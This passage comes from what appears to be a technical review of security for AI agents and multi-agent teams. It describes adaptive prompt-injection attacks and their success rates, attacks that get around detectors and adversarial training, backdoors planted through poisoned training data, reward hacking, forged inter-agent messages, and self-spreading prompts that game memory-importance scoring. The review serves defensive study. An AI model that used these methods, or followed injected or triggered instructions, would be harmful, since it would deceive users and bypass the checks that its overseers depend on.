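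They chose 1,024 tasks and first gave each agent the original injection. If it failed, one model reviewed the agent's behaviour to work out why, and another revised the injection's wording, formatting or position on the page. The search stopped after a success or 64 attempts. Some injections were meant to change the agent's answer, and others to change the state of the system, such as its files or messages. Below are the percentages of tasks on which the attack succeeded.

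| Model behind the agent | Original injection | After adaptation | Adapted, state goals | Adapted, answer goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05 | 30.66 | 7.90 | 40.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 65.23 | 28.52 | 81.43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 78.81 | 59.45 | 86.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93 | 92.87 | 83.51 | 96.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00 | 93.55 | 82.13 | 98.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93 | 95.02 | 90.03 | 96.86 |
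| Kimi K2 | 0.59 | 95.41 | 91.41 | 97.00 |

The fixed test's ranking is misleading, because Kimi K2 looks safer than Sonnet 5 against the original injections but is far weaker against adapted ones.

Some of the increase could come from repetition, the problem Chouldechova and colleagues found in jailbreak comparisons. If GPT-5.5 had faced the original injection in 64 independent attempts, the attack would have succeeded on at most 1 − (1 − 0.0049)^64, or about 27 per cent of tasks. The observed 65 per cent is much higher, so the revisions helped. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 73 per cent, well above the observed 31, so repetition alone could account for the whole rise. Repeating the unaltered injection 64 times would have shown how much of the increase came from repetition, but Chen and colleagues do not report such a run.

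The attacks succeeded against all seven agents on 284 tasks. Sonnet 5, the most resistant agent, failed on about 314, so on roughly nine in ten of the tasks where it failed, every other agent failed too. This overlap suggests that some tasks are easy to attack whichever model does them, and that a second opinion from another company's model is less useful than it seems. It does not show that one injection works against every model, because the injections were different for each agent.

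### Detectors and training against attacks

An input check looks for injections before the agent reads the text. Chen and colleagues asked sixteen models to classify their test pages. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of the sixteen, but it wrongly flagged 14 to 15 per cent of the clean pages. A much smaller detector that the researchers trained on their page pairs caught about 98 per cent of the injected HTML pages and wrongly flagged 1.35 per cent of the clean ones. It costs about 18 cents per thousand pages.

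Half of the test pages contained an injection, but few inboxes have a rate that high. If one document in a thousand contained an injection, this detector would catch about 98 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 documents and raise about 1,350 false alarms. A clerk who checked every alarm would find an attack in roughly one of every fifteen. That much checking is probably acceptable for large payments but not for every document.

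Detectors are also sensitive to format. When the researchers converted the pages from HTML to Markdown, a simpler text format, the injections remained intact, but the detection rate fell. It fell by about 14 to 16 percentage points for some subtle attacks, such as those that claim to change the user's preferences, but by only 4 points for blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions.

A model can recognise an injection and still obey it. In three quarters of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, it had flagged the same page when asked separately. Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on nearly 20 per cent of pages, far above its 2.05 per cent in the fixed test, probably because the measure was looser. Another model judged whether the agent had followed the injection, whereas the fixed test checked for a specific goal.

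Adversarial training is meant to fix the model itself by showing it attacks during training and rewarding the right response. In the simplest version, developers collect attacks once and train on them, while more demanding versions generate new attacks as the model changes. Liu and colleagues describe one that repeatedly alters the numerical representation of a prompt in the direction that most disrupts the model's response, and another that disables the internal signal associated with refusing, so the model has to learn to refuse without it.

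In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. They used automated search, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from the results of earlier attacks to write better ones) and a contest with more than 500 people.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions or markers remind the model of the user's real task. | Above 95% for all three defences |
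| Training on attacks | The model learns from examples of attacks. | 96% to 100% for all three |
| Detectors | A separate model or service screens the text. | 71% for one, above 90% for three |
| Hidden checks | The system runs a test whose details the attacker should not know. | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

Against one of the trained models, a fixed set of injections succeeded 2 per cent of the time, while adapted ones succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Most of the successful attacks on the trained models imitated system messages, as one would expect if the models rely on learned markers. Nasr and colleagues argue that adversarial training gives real robustness only when the search for attacks runs inside the training loop, and then only against the kinds of attack it searches for.

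These attackers had advantages that a real one may lack. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power and gave the attacker each detector's confidence score, whereas the fraudster in the purchasing office example sees only whether the money arrives. If the office uses a publicly available model, however, he can build his own imitation of the reader and test injections on it. The results of Hofer and colleagues suggest that an injection that works on his invented invoices may also work on the real ones.

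A detector is still worth running because it stops many careless attacks with few resources. Most injections on live websites seem careless, since they rarely succeeded as written.

### Unpredictable abilities

The survey's example of an unforeseen ability, GPT-4's skill at writing attack code, is out of date. A more recent example is the ability to write injections. Chen and colleagues used three general-purpose models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V3.1, to write the injections that defeated their seven agents. Hofer and colleagues found that stronger models wrote more effective injections, although some models with safety training refused to write any.

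The matching defence is to test what a model can do before giving it a job. One success shows that the model has an ability, but repeated failure doesn't rule it out. A model that fails all of 100 independent attempts could still have a success rate of about 3 per cent, the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05. At that rate, someone who could try a thousand times would almost certainly succeed. The 3 per cent figure also applies only to the tasks, tools and instructions in the test. GPT-4, for instance, had official descriptions of the software flaws it attacked, so a test without them would have measured a different ability.

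A model that refuses to write attack code gets the same test score as one that cannot write it, but a jailbreak or further training may remove the refusal. Testers therefore need to measure a model's ability separately from its tendency to refuse, preferably on a version without safety training.

Because testing leaves this uncertainty, Liu and colleagues recommend giving each task to a model with no more ability than it needs. A model that extracts a name, an amount and an account number does not need the ability to attack a network. They also warn that even small models can have unexpected skills. Liu and colleagues do not discuss the possibility that small models are easier to deceive. Hofer and colleagues' attack worked about nine times as often on Qwen3-4B as on GPT-5. For an agent that reads documents from strangers, resistance to injection probably matters more than a lack of hacking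 skill.

### Memorised data and confidential context

A model can reveal private text that it memorised in training or that is in its current context. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) lists personal details, passwords for software services and company data among the training data that a model can reveal. It also notes that ordinary software can leak private data. For example, a fault in an open-source component of ChatGPT exposed users' names, email addresses and payment details, and no change to the model would have prevented it.

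Researchers test for memorisation by giving a model the start of a passage from its training data and checking whether it reproduces the rest word for word. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, did this with about a million passages, prompting with 50 tokens and checking the next 50. They found some memorisation in every ordinary model in Google's Gemma family, but none in VaultGemma, which Google had trained from the start with differential privacy.

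Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of a calculation. Let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness, let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of training data that differ in one record, and let *S* be any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such *D*, *D*′ and *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

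The smaller ε is, the less difference a record can make. δ is a small allowance for cases in which the main limit fails.

Suppose a model trained without a certain contract would correctly guess the bank account number in it once in a million answers to some question. If the contract is one record in the training data and ε is 2, a model trained with it will give the number at most *e*², or about 7.4, times in a million, ignoring δ. If ε is 8, the limit is nearly 3,000 in a million, or 0.3 per cent.

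The usual training method calculates how each example would change the model, shrinks any change above a fixed size, sums the changes and adds random noise. This limits how much any single example can affect the model, and the noise obscures its remaining effect. The model can still learn patterns that many examples share.

VaultGemma has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. Its record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may hold several documents or only part of one. The guarantee weakens if the same text appears more than once, because the values of ε add up. With three copies of the contract, ε for the contract is 6 and the limit in the example rises to about 400 in a million. The training data could contain up to seven copies of some documents, and with seven copies the formula sets no limit in this example. The memorisation test still found nothing, which is reassuring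 but weaker evidence than a proof.

This defence makes the model less capable. The benchmark scores below compare VaultGemma with Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size, and GPT-2, from 2019.

| Test (score in per cent) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
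| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

VaultGemma differs from Gemma 3 in more than privacy, since it used the older design and data of Gemma 2. But Sinha and colleagues themselves estimate that private training is about five years behind ordinary training.

Firms more often adapt an existing model to their own data, which developers call fine-tuning, and protecting privacy sharply lowers accuracy there too. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested a small Llama model on whether one sentence follows from another. The model's accuracy was 79.5 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, but 46.2 per cent after private fine-tuning with ε at 3 and 48.3 per cent with ε at 8. Relaxing the privacy limit from a factor of about 20 to about 3,000 therefore raised accuracy by only two points. Private fine-tuning also protects only the new data,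 and whatever the model memorised earlier stays in it.

Differential privacy in training does not protect confidential information in the context. If a clerk asks the reader model about a contract, the model's context contains the full contract, and an injection elsewhere in the file may get the model to repeat it. Keeping the secret out of the context is more effective. Liu and colleagues describe a system in which a small local model removes personal, medical or financial details before a larger model receives the text. This fails when the task requires one of those details, such as an account number that the reader model must extract.

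### Toxic and misaligned answers

A model can give an offensive, biased or false answer without any attacker. Liu and colleagues imagine a financial adviser that invents investment statistics and a hospital assistant that gives biased recommendations. The usual defence is preference training, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. In a common version, the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

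1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))),

where *r* is the score the reward model gives an answer. If A scores two points higher than B, the prediction is that about 88 per cent of people will prefer A. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Some versions use separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, so that a very useful answer cannot make up for a dangerous one unnoticed.

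Preference training can only teach what the people comparing answers could recognise. If they had no invoice to check, they may have preferred a confident wrong amount to an admission that the figure was illegible. The language model may also learn to get high scores from the reward model in ways people would not endorse, which researchers call reward hacking. Its good behaviour may not carry over to situations unlike those in training. In the tests by Hagag and colleagues, for example, GPT-5.4 working alone completed more harmful tasks on the desktop than in the browser. The two sets contained different requests, so the comparison is loose, but a firm that had tested only the browser would have been too confident in the model's safety.

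An output filter can catch some of what preference training misses, mainly insults, threats and dangerous instructions. It is much less effective against false statements in polite language. An invoice summary that gives 8,400 euros instead of 840 contains nothing toxic, and only a comparison with the invoice or the order will reveal the mistake. The checker is therefore a better defence against misaligned output for the purchasing office than a filter would be, provided the checker works from the documents and not from the reader's summary.

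### Poisoned training data and backdoors

The survey's table of threats leaves out attacks on the training data. An attacker who can get documents into that data may be able to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Since developers collect much of their training text from the public web, the attacker may not need access to the developer's systems.

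*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents for a large model as for a small one. Researchers had assumed that the attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

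Because gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, the researchers also tested a more harmful behaviour in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the backdoor. The model still refused when the trigger was absent, even if the input contained a similar phrase, so an ordinary safety test would probably have missed the backdoor.

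It is unclear how often such a backdoor would survive in a finished product. Souly and colleagues did not put their poisoned models through the safety training that normally follows, and they found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. They also tested only simple behaviours. A backdoor that made a payments agent divert money under particular circumstances might need many more poisoned documents, or might not be possible this way.

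Defenders can filter the training data, continue training on clean data, or search the finished model for triggers. Filtering is hard when so few documents are poisoned, and a search has no clear stopping point because almost any phrase could be the trigger. Differential privacy limits the influence of each record, but its formal guarantee weakens with each additional poisoned record. With 250 poisoned documents, even an ε of 2 for a single record becomes at least 500 for the whole group, which is too large to guarantee any protection. The clipping and noise used in differentially private training may still weaken an attack in practice.

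The purchasing office cannot inspect the training data of a model it rents, but it can avoid using the same model to do the work and check it. Its reader and checker currently share a model, so one trigger on an invoice could affect both.

### When the input comes from another agent

Differential privacy and clean training data work regardless of who queries the model, because they limit what it learned in training. Neither helps with a document that another agent passes to the model.

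Preference training depends on the model recognising a harmful request, and another agent may pass on only a harmless-looking part of it. That seems to be why Hagag and colleagues' browser specialists almost never refused. Adversarial training teaches a model not to follow instructions in documents and tool results, but the payments agent is supposed to follow instructions from the orchestrator. Nasr and colleagues tested text from users and tools, so their already poor results do not cover attacks that arrive through an agent authorised to give the model instructions.

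Input detectors may do even worse, because their accuracy changed when only the format of a page did, and an agent's summary changes much more than the format. When the reader agent summarises the fraudulent invoice, the hidden instruction may disappear, leaving only the statement that the supplier has confirmed a new account. A detector on the payments agent would then have no injection to find. The office should therefore screen documents where they enter, since a detector on the reader agent would at least check the original text.

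An output filter on the reader can block abuse or dangerous instructions, but a plausible account number contains nothing for it to flag. One of the hidden checks that Nasr and colleagues broke runs the agent a second time with a different request and looks for suspicious tool calls that appear in both runs. Even if this check worked perfectly, it could not protect the office at this point, because the harm is in the text the reader writes and the reader makes no payment.

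The difference between answer goals and state goals in *BrowseSafe++* is therefore more worrying for a team than for a single agent. Sonnet 5 gave the attacker's answer on 41 per cent of the tasks with answer goals but took the attacker's action on only 8 per cent of those with state goals. For an agent working alone, the 8 per cent may be the figure that matters. In the purchasing office, the attacker only needs to change the reader's answer, because the payments agent will act on it.

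## Attacks carried by messages and shared memory

The false account number on the fraudster's invoice does no harm until it reaches the payments agent. Someone on the office's network could put it in a forged message from the orchestrator, or substitute it for the account number in a real one. The reader could mistake the number on the invoice for a real one and pass it on in a genuine message. The number could also stay in the shared case file for months after someone has deleted the invoice, until an agent uses that number for another order.

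A defence against one of these mechanisms may do nothing about the others. Liu and colleagues classify forgery as insecure communication and the spread of an attack from one compromised agent to its peers as expanded attack surface, though self-spreading prompts appear in both classes. They have no separate class for harmful content that remains after its source is gone.

### Forged and altered messages

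*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests an attacker who controls the messages reaching one agent but cannot change the agent itself. The attacker uses a language model to read the intercepted messages, judge how well its earlier instructions worked, and write new ones. The targets were teams of three to six agents that answered science questions or wrote short programs. In some tests, the attacker tried to cause a particular wrong output, such as an answer letter four places too late in the alphabet, or an extra function that scans the names of the user's files. In others, the attacker tried to make the team refuse to work. With GPT-4o and AutoGen, a common framework, the attack succeeded on the following percentages of tasks.

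| Goal of the attack | Chain | Tree | Mesh | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a biology question | 93.1 | 40.7 | 43.9 | 51.5 |
| Extra function in a program (HumanEval) | 95.2 | 90.4 | 96.3 | 82.6 |
| Refusal to answer a biology question | 96.3 | 93.7 | 94.9 | 89.2 |
| Refusal to write a program (HumanEval) | 86.5 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 84.9 |

The chain did far worse than the mesh on wrong answers. The last agent in the chain receives only what the deceived agent sends it, whereas agents in a mesh can see one another's contributions and object to them. The mesh agents seldom objected to the extra function, presumably because the program still worked.

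The attacker's position mattered at least as much as the topology. In the mesh, where the agents spoke in a fixed order, intercepting messages to the third speaker instead of the second raised the success rate for wrong biology answers from 43.9 to 95.3 per cent, slightly above the chain's rate. A more authoritative and insistent writing style also raised the attacker's success rate in the tree, from 19.5 to 40.7 per cent. Two of the paper's tables give conflicting results for the other framework it tested, so small differences deserve little weight.

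He et al. also attacked two existing systems that imitate a software company. In MetaGPT, whose agents work in a chain, the attacker got the extra function into 76 to 100 per cent of programs, whichever agent's messages it controlled. In ChatDev, it succeeded 45 to 69 per cent of the time through the chief technology officer or the programmer, but never through the chief executive or the chief product officer. ChatDev fixes the goal and expected output of each phase, and the two executives take no part in the coding phase. This is good evidence that narrow message formats can block an attack. However, messages to the executives may still be unsafe, since an attacker could use them to try to change the product's requirements instead of its code.

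Impersonation can start before agents exchange any messages about the task. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents from different developers work together, each agent publishes a card describing its abilities, and other agents may use these cards to choose which agent to give a task to. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) added a malicious copy of a ticket-booking agent and had GPT-4o and a Gemini model choose between cards for 106 booking tasks. The models chose the card with the longer description about 90 per cent of the time. Given one favourable and one unfavourable description, they chose the favourable one about 98 per cent of the time. An attacker can therefore get its agent chosen by writing a longer or more favourable description, without breaking into any system. The purchasing office could prevent this with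 a fixed list of approved agents, but it could then no longer find new ones automatically.

In some experimental systems, agents pass each other the numbers a model has computed while reading, instead of text, so that the next agent can continue from them. This saves time and may preserve detail that a summary would lose. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, attacked such a system, in which a planner, a critic, a refiner and a judge worked on problems in turn. They recorded the numbers in runs where the system answered correctly and in runs where an attack written in ordinary text made it fail. They then used the differences to calculate a change to the numbers that could reproduce the failure without any hostile text.

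On school mathematics problems, the system normally got 87 per cent right. When the numbers in a single handoff were changed, the most effective method cut this to between 3 and 20 per cent, and a simpler one cut it to between 43 and 50 per cent. On a multiple-choice science test, accuracy fell from 91 per cent to zero in the worst case. Random guessing would have scored well above zero, so the change must have steered the system away from correct answers. These are the strongest results from a search over many settings, so a typical attack would do less damage.

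The attacker in Wang and colleagues' tests needs access to the software that runs the models, so the threat comes from infrastructure attackers, not suppliers. The attack is still a reason for caution about hidden handoffs, because an administrator reading the office's message logs would find nothing wrong.

### What a signature proves

The usual defences against forged and altered messages are encryption and digital signatures. Encryption hides a message from outsiders. A signature is a short code calculated from the message and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this text. If the text includes a serial number, the receiver can also reject a genuine message, such as a request for payment, that an outsider has copied and sent again.

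If the office's agents accept only signed messages, an outsider who edits the orchestrator's request cannot produce a valid signature for the new version. The same check would stop the attacker described by He and colleagues, provided that attacker had none of the agents' keys. It would also reveal whether someone changed a hidden handoff after the sending agent signed it. It would not help if the compromised software changed the numbers before the agent signed the message.

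Signatures do not protect against an invoice that deceives the reader. The reader writes a false summary and signs it with its own valid key. The orchestrator verifies that the summary came from the reader, then signs a payment request. The payments agent verifies that the request came from the orchestrator and sends the money to the fraudster.

A signature is therefore evidence of who sent a statement, but not evidence that the statement is true or that its original author had any right to give instructions. Likewise, a signature on an A2A card can show which company published the card, but not that its agent is any good.

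The regular supplier's signature is much better evidence of the correct account number than the reader's, because the supplier knows its own. If the supplier signed every invoice, the office's software could reject the fraudster's imitation before the reader opened it.

### Genuine agents that pass on bad instructions

An injected instruction often affects only the agent that reads it. A self-spreading prompt makes each agent repeat the whole prompt in its output, so the next agent receives it too. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) was an early demonstration, using agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Its prompt replaces each agent's task with a new one based on the agent's role, and includes a space where stolen data can accumulate as the prompt passes between agents.

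Lee and Tiwari tested prompt injections on agents that worked in a line. The first agent read emails, web pages or PDF files, and the others turned its findings into a finished answer. The attacks aimed to put scams, malicious links or false content in that answer. One version copied itself from agent to agent, while a simpler version got the first agent to pass on an instruction once. When every agent could see the whole conversation, the self-copying version had a success rate about 14 per cent higher than the simpler one with GPT-4o, and about three times as high with GPT-3.5.

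When each agent received only part of the earlier conversation, the self-spreading prompt did about 20 per cent worse, because the attack ended if a single agent failed to repeat it. The simple injection rarely spread beyond two agents. Self-copying therefore matters most in systems that restrict what agents can see.

Copying the prompt from agent to agent did not always help the attack. Stealing data required at least three agents to cooperate: one to read the infected document, one to open the database, and one to write code that sent the data out. With more than three agents and a shared conversation, the simple injection was slightly better at stealing data. Lee and Tiwari suggest that copying the prompt gave each agent an extra step that it could get wrong.

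They also conclude that GPT-4o is better than GPT-3.5 at ignoring attacks but more dangerous once infected. The evidence that GPT-4o is better at ignoring attacks is weak. They report that it ignored 66 per cent of self-spreading attacks and GPT-3.5 only 9 per cent, but these figures come from a breakdown of why attacks failed, so they are probably percentages of failed attacks, not of all attacks. Overall, GPT-3.5 resisted infection more often, mainly because it made mistakes while trying to obey the injected instructions. Both models are now old, so we can infer little about current models from these results.

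A self-spreading prompt can also do harm just by keeping agents busy. *CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces one that makes an agent repeat the same useless response indefinitely and send the prompt to all its neighbours. The instructions look harmless, so safety training is unlikely to make a model refuse them. The paper compares this attack with an earlier one that tells an agent to repeat its last action many times and ask others to do the same. The ranges below cover four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

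| Topology | Agents blocked by CORBA (%) | Agents blocked by the earlier attack (%) | Turns until CORBA's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 78–88 | 43–45 | 5.5–6.7 |
| Ring | 85–98 | 47–57 | 4.4–5.5 |
| Tree | 57–92 | 37–52 | 4.9–7.6 |
| Star | 92–98 | 72–82 | 3.7–4.4 |
| Random links | 67–75 | 32–57 | 5.8–6.3 |

The star fared worst because its central agent passes everything on. The chain did better here, although it was the weakest topology when He and colleagues' attacker tried to change answers. A chain slows contagion but also removes the agents that might have objected to a false message.

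Every infected message in the experiments with Prompt Infection and CORBA came from a genuine member of the group, so checking signatures would not have blocked any of them.

Later work also studies infections that don't spread through messages alone. The review by Yang and colleagues describes AgentWorm, which spreads through messages, stored data and the actions agents take afterwards. It also covers research on agents that create other agents. The new agents may inherit a compromised memory or the permissions that go with it.

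### When an infection grows

A simple calculation borrowed from epidemiology shows when a self-spreading prompt will take over a group. Suppose an infected agent sends the prompt to *k* agents that do not yet have it, and each becomes infected with probability *q*. The average number of new infections per infected agent is

*R* = *k* × *q*.

If *R* is above one, the infection usually grows until it runs out of agents to infect; below one, it dies out.

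In a chain where messages travel one way, each agent has at most one successor, so *R* cannot exceed one. With ten agents and a *q* of 0.8, an infection that starts at the top of the chain reaches about 4.5 agents on average, counting the first, and reaches the last one with probability 0.8^9, or 13 per cent. In a mesh of ten agents with the same *q*, the first infected agent can reach nine others, so *R* starts at 7.2 and almost every agent is infected after two rounds.

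If *q* is 0.2, the infection has about one chance in two million of reaching the last agent in the chain. In the mesh, *R* still starts at 1.8, and it would start below one only if *q* were below one in nine, or about 11 per cent.

A low *R* is less reassuring when the target is close to the entry point. In the purchasing office, the payments agent is two steps from the reader. With a *q* of 0.8, a bad instruction reaches it 64 per cent of the time, even when the agents are connected in a chain.

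The calculation also assumes that each agent tries to infect its neighbour only once, whereas CORBA's agents keep trying. If each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 per cent. Repeated attempts may explain why CORBA blocked most of the agents even in a chain, though its chain also let neighbours exchange messages in both directions.

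Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, worked out the mathematics for a much larger group and simulated up to a million agents that could look at pictures and chatted in random pairs. In each round, half the agents chose a picture from their own album and asked a partner about it, and the picture then entered the partner's album. The attacker put one altered picture in one album, designed so that agents would select it whatever they were looking for and both agents in the chat would then produce harmful text. After 27 to 31 rounds, the picture had infected almost all of the million agents.

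Let β be the probability that an infected agent infects the partner it questions, and γ the probability that an infected agent recovers in a given round, for example because newer pictures push the bad one out of its album. If *c* is the infected share of the group, its rate of change is

d*c*/d*t* = β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 − γ*c*.

The factor of two appears because an agent asks questions in only half the rounds. An infected agent stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average, so early in the outbreak *R* = β/(2γ). If β is at most 2γ, *R* is at most one and the infection dies out. Otherwise the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β.

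If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, *R* is 4 and the infected share of agents settles at three quarters. Halving β lowers that share to half. To end the outbreak, a defender would have to reduce β to 0.2 or raise γ to 0.4. Gu and colleagues propose this condition as a test for defences but leave open how to build a defence that meets it.

A larger group gives little protection, because the infection grows exponentially at first. If every contact infects and no agent recovers, the infection takes only about 14 rounds longer to spread through a billion agents than through a million. The formula behind this estimate is approximate: it predicts about 32 rounds to infect 90 per cent of a million agents, slightly more than the simulation took.

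All the agents in Agent Smith ran on the same model, which matters because the formulas assume that each agent resists infection independently. If the agents share a model, an average *q* of 0.2 might mean that one prompt in five works on every agent and the other four work on none. The last agent in the ten-agent chain would then become infected 20 per cent of the time instead of once in two million. Using different models should help, though perhaps less than hoped, given how much the models' failures overlapped in *BrowseSafe++*.

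Some experiments found much less spread. Qiao and colleagues put three agents built on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, in a group chat and gave one of them a secret. Prompt injection mostly failed to extract it. In the one case where the agent revealed the secret, the other two did not repeat it.

This is encouraging, but it hardly limits *q*. If each of the two agents had a 0.78 probability of repeating the secret, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that neither did. The researchers ran each test only three to five times. They also tested whether agents would repeat a secret they had happened to see, which is quite different from testing a prompt designed to make them repeat it. In their other group tests, where all the agents received an injection, a prompt that worked on one agent was likely to work on the others, which supports the worry about shared models.

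### Content that outlives its source

Messages eventually leave an agent's context, but a memory store can bring them back. In another experiment, Lee and Tiwari simulated a town of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. Each agent had its own memory and could recall three entries at a time. The software chose the entries by how recent, relevant and important they were. A language model scored importance from 1 to 10.

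An ordinary infectious prompt scored 1.94 with GPT-4o, lost out to other memories, and disappeared after about three turns. Adding an instruction aimed at the scoring model raised the score to a perfect 10. The infection then reached all 10 agents in the smallest town in 4.7 turns on average, and all 50 in the largest in about 11. The attack worked because the scoring model could follow instructions in the text it was judging. A score calculated by ordinary software, for example from who wrote the entry, would not have this weakness.

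Each agent in the town had a private memory, so the prompt had to infect them one conversation at a time. A shared store is more dangerous because one entry can reach every agent that opens it. Suppose the office's agents open a supplier's notes twenty times a month, and each time has a 10 per cent chance of copying a false account number into another record. The entry produces two copies a month on average, or about one if someone deletes it after two weeks. Deleting bad entries quickly can therefore stop the error from spreading, even if the agents are no harder to deceive.

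Yang and colleagues stress that stopping an attack does not undo it. By the time the office notices the fraudster's invoice, the account number may be in the case file, a summary, the supplier's record and a scheduled payment. Deleting the invoice and replacing the reader would leave these copies in place. To recover, the office has to find and correct everything that came from the invoice, cancel any permissions that depended on it, and check that payments are going to the right account again. Researchers have tested this kind of recovery much less than prevention.

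### Provenance labels and separate memories

A provenance label records where a piece of content came from. The simplest kind names the agent that sent a message. Lee and Tiwari tested such a label, which they call LLM Tagging, both on its own and combined with other defences that add markers or instructions to the text.

| Defence | Result against self-spreading prompts |
|---|---|
| Sender's name on each message | Reduced attack success by only 5% |
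| Special symbol marking agents' text | 76% of attacks succeeded |
| Symbol and sender's name | No attacks succeeded |
| Instruction to keep to the user's request, and sender's name | 3% succeeded |
| User's request repeated around agents' text, and sender's name | 16% succeeded |

The combination's perfect score may not last. The symbol alone also stopped every attack until the researchers changed the prompt's format to get around it. They wrote all their attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated ones can defeat defences of this kind, as Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks later did.

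The sender's name did so little because it gives the receiving agent no reason for doubt. In the office, the payments agent would see, correctly, that the message came from the orchestrator. A useful label would identify the account number as coming from a document sent by an outsider. The label would have to stay with the number through every summary and every copy in memory, and ordinary software would have to attach it, because a deceived model might leave it out.

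The system needs to act on the label, for example by blocking any change to a supplier's record that comes from an outside document. Labels also help the office recover, since it can search its records for everything that came from the bad document.

When a model combines several sources, however, software usually cannot determine which source each sentence came from. The safe rule is to give the summary the labels of everything the model read. But after a few steps, most of the office's records would then carry an "outside document" label, and the warning would lose its value. Keeping names, amounts and account numbers in separate fields, each with its own label, avoids much of this problem.

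Dividing shared memory into sections limits how far a bad entry can spread. The office could give each agent its own section of the case file and let the payments agent open only the approved amount and account. A false delivery date or a self-spreading prompt in the reader's notes would then not reach the payments agent through the case file. But the division might also keep the database agent from seeing a genuine warning in those notes.

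### Graph-based detection and limits on topology

A monitor that reads one message at a time may miss an infection that is obvious from the pattern of messages. Graph-based detectors treat the agents as points and their messages as lines between them. They flag agents whose behaviour differs from their neighbours' or changes after a particular message, and the system can then cut those agents off. Yang and colleagues list several such detectors, including G-Safeguard, that between them use network structure, message content and agents' past behaviour.

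Such a detector suits CORBA and other self-spreading prompts, because similar text appears at one agent after another. It does not have to be perfect. In the earlier example with β at 0.8 and γ at 0.1, if the detector isolates each infected agent with probability 0.3 per round, infected agents stop spreading the prompt at a combined rate of about 0.4 per round. *R* then falls from 4 to about 1, and the outbreak no longer grows.

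It would do much less against the fraudster, who needs only one ordinary-looking summary and one payment, so no pattern has time to form. A detector that caught three in ten such messages would still allow seven of every ten thefts.

Detectors are also limited by how much of the system they can observe. According to Yang and colleagues, a monitor beside one agent may see its exchanges in detail but miss what happens elsewhere, while a central monitor covers more of the system but may have to rely on rough logs. An attacker who can alter those logs can hide from the central monitor. A detector that acts only after a message is delivered may also be too late to stop a payment or a change to a supplier's record. SAIGuard, a system in their review, predicts how a message will affect the receiver and can block it before delivery.

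The defender can also remove links in advance. In the ten-agent mesh with a *q* of 0.2, limiting each agent to links with four others reduces *R* from 1.8 to 0.8. The limit has to cover shared memory too, or the infection will spread through it. With fewer links, the agents can check each other's work less freely.

The table below compares the defences across the three mechanisms.

| Defence | Forged or altered message | Genuine but deceived agent | Bad content left in memory |
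|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Hides messages from outsiders | No effect | No effect |
| Signatures | Expose changes and false senders | No effect, because the signature is valid | Show who wrote an entry, not whether it is true |
| Provenance labels | Useful only if nobody can alter the label | Let software reject content from outsiders | Help find copies of a bad entry |
| Graph-based detection | May notice unusual messages | Good for repeated spread, poor for a single lie | Works only if the logs cover memory |
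| Fewer links | Gives an outsider fewer messages to alter | Reduces the number of agents exposed | No effect unless it covers memory |
| Separate memories | No effect on messages | Close routes around the orchestrator | Reduce the number of agents that read an entry |

### The cost to cooperation

Defences against the spread of infectious prompts make agents trust one another less, so they work together less efficiently. Liu and colleagues cite an evaluation of this trade-off by Peigné and colleagues (2025).

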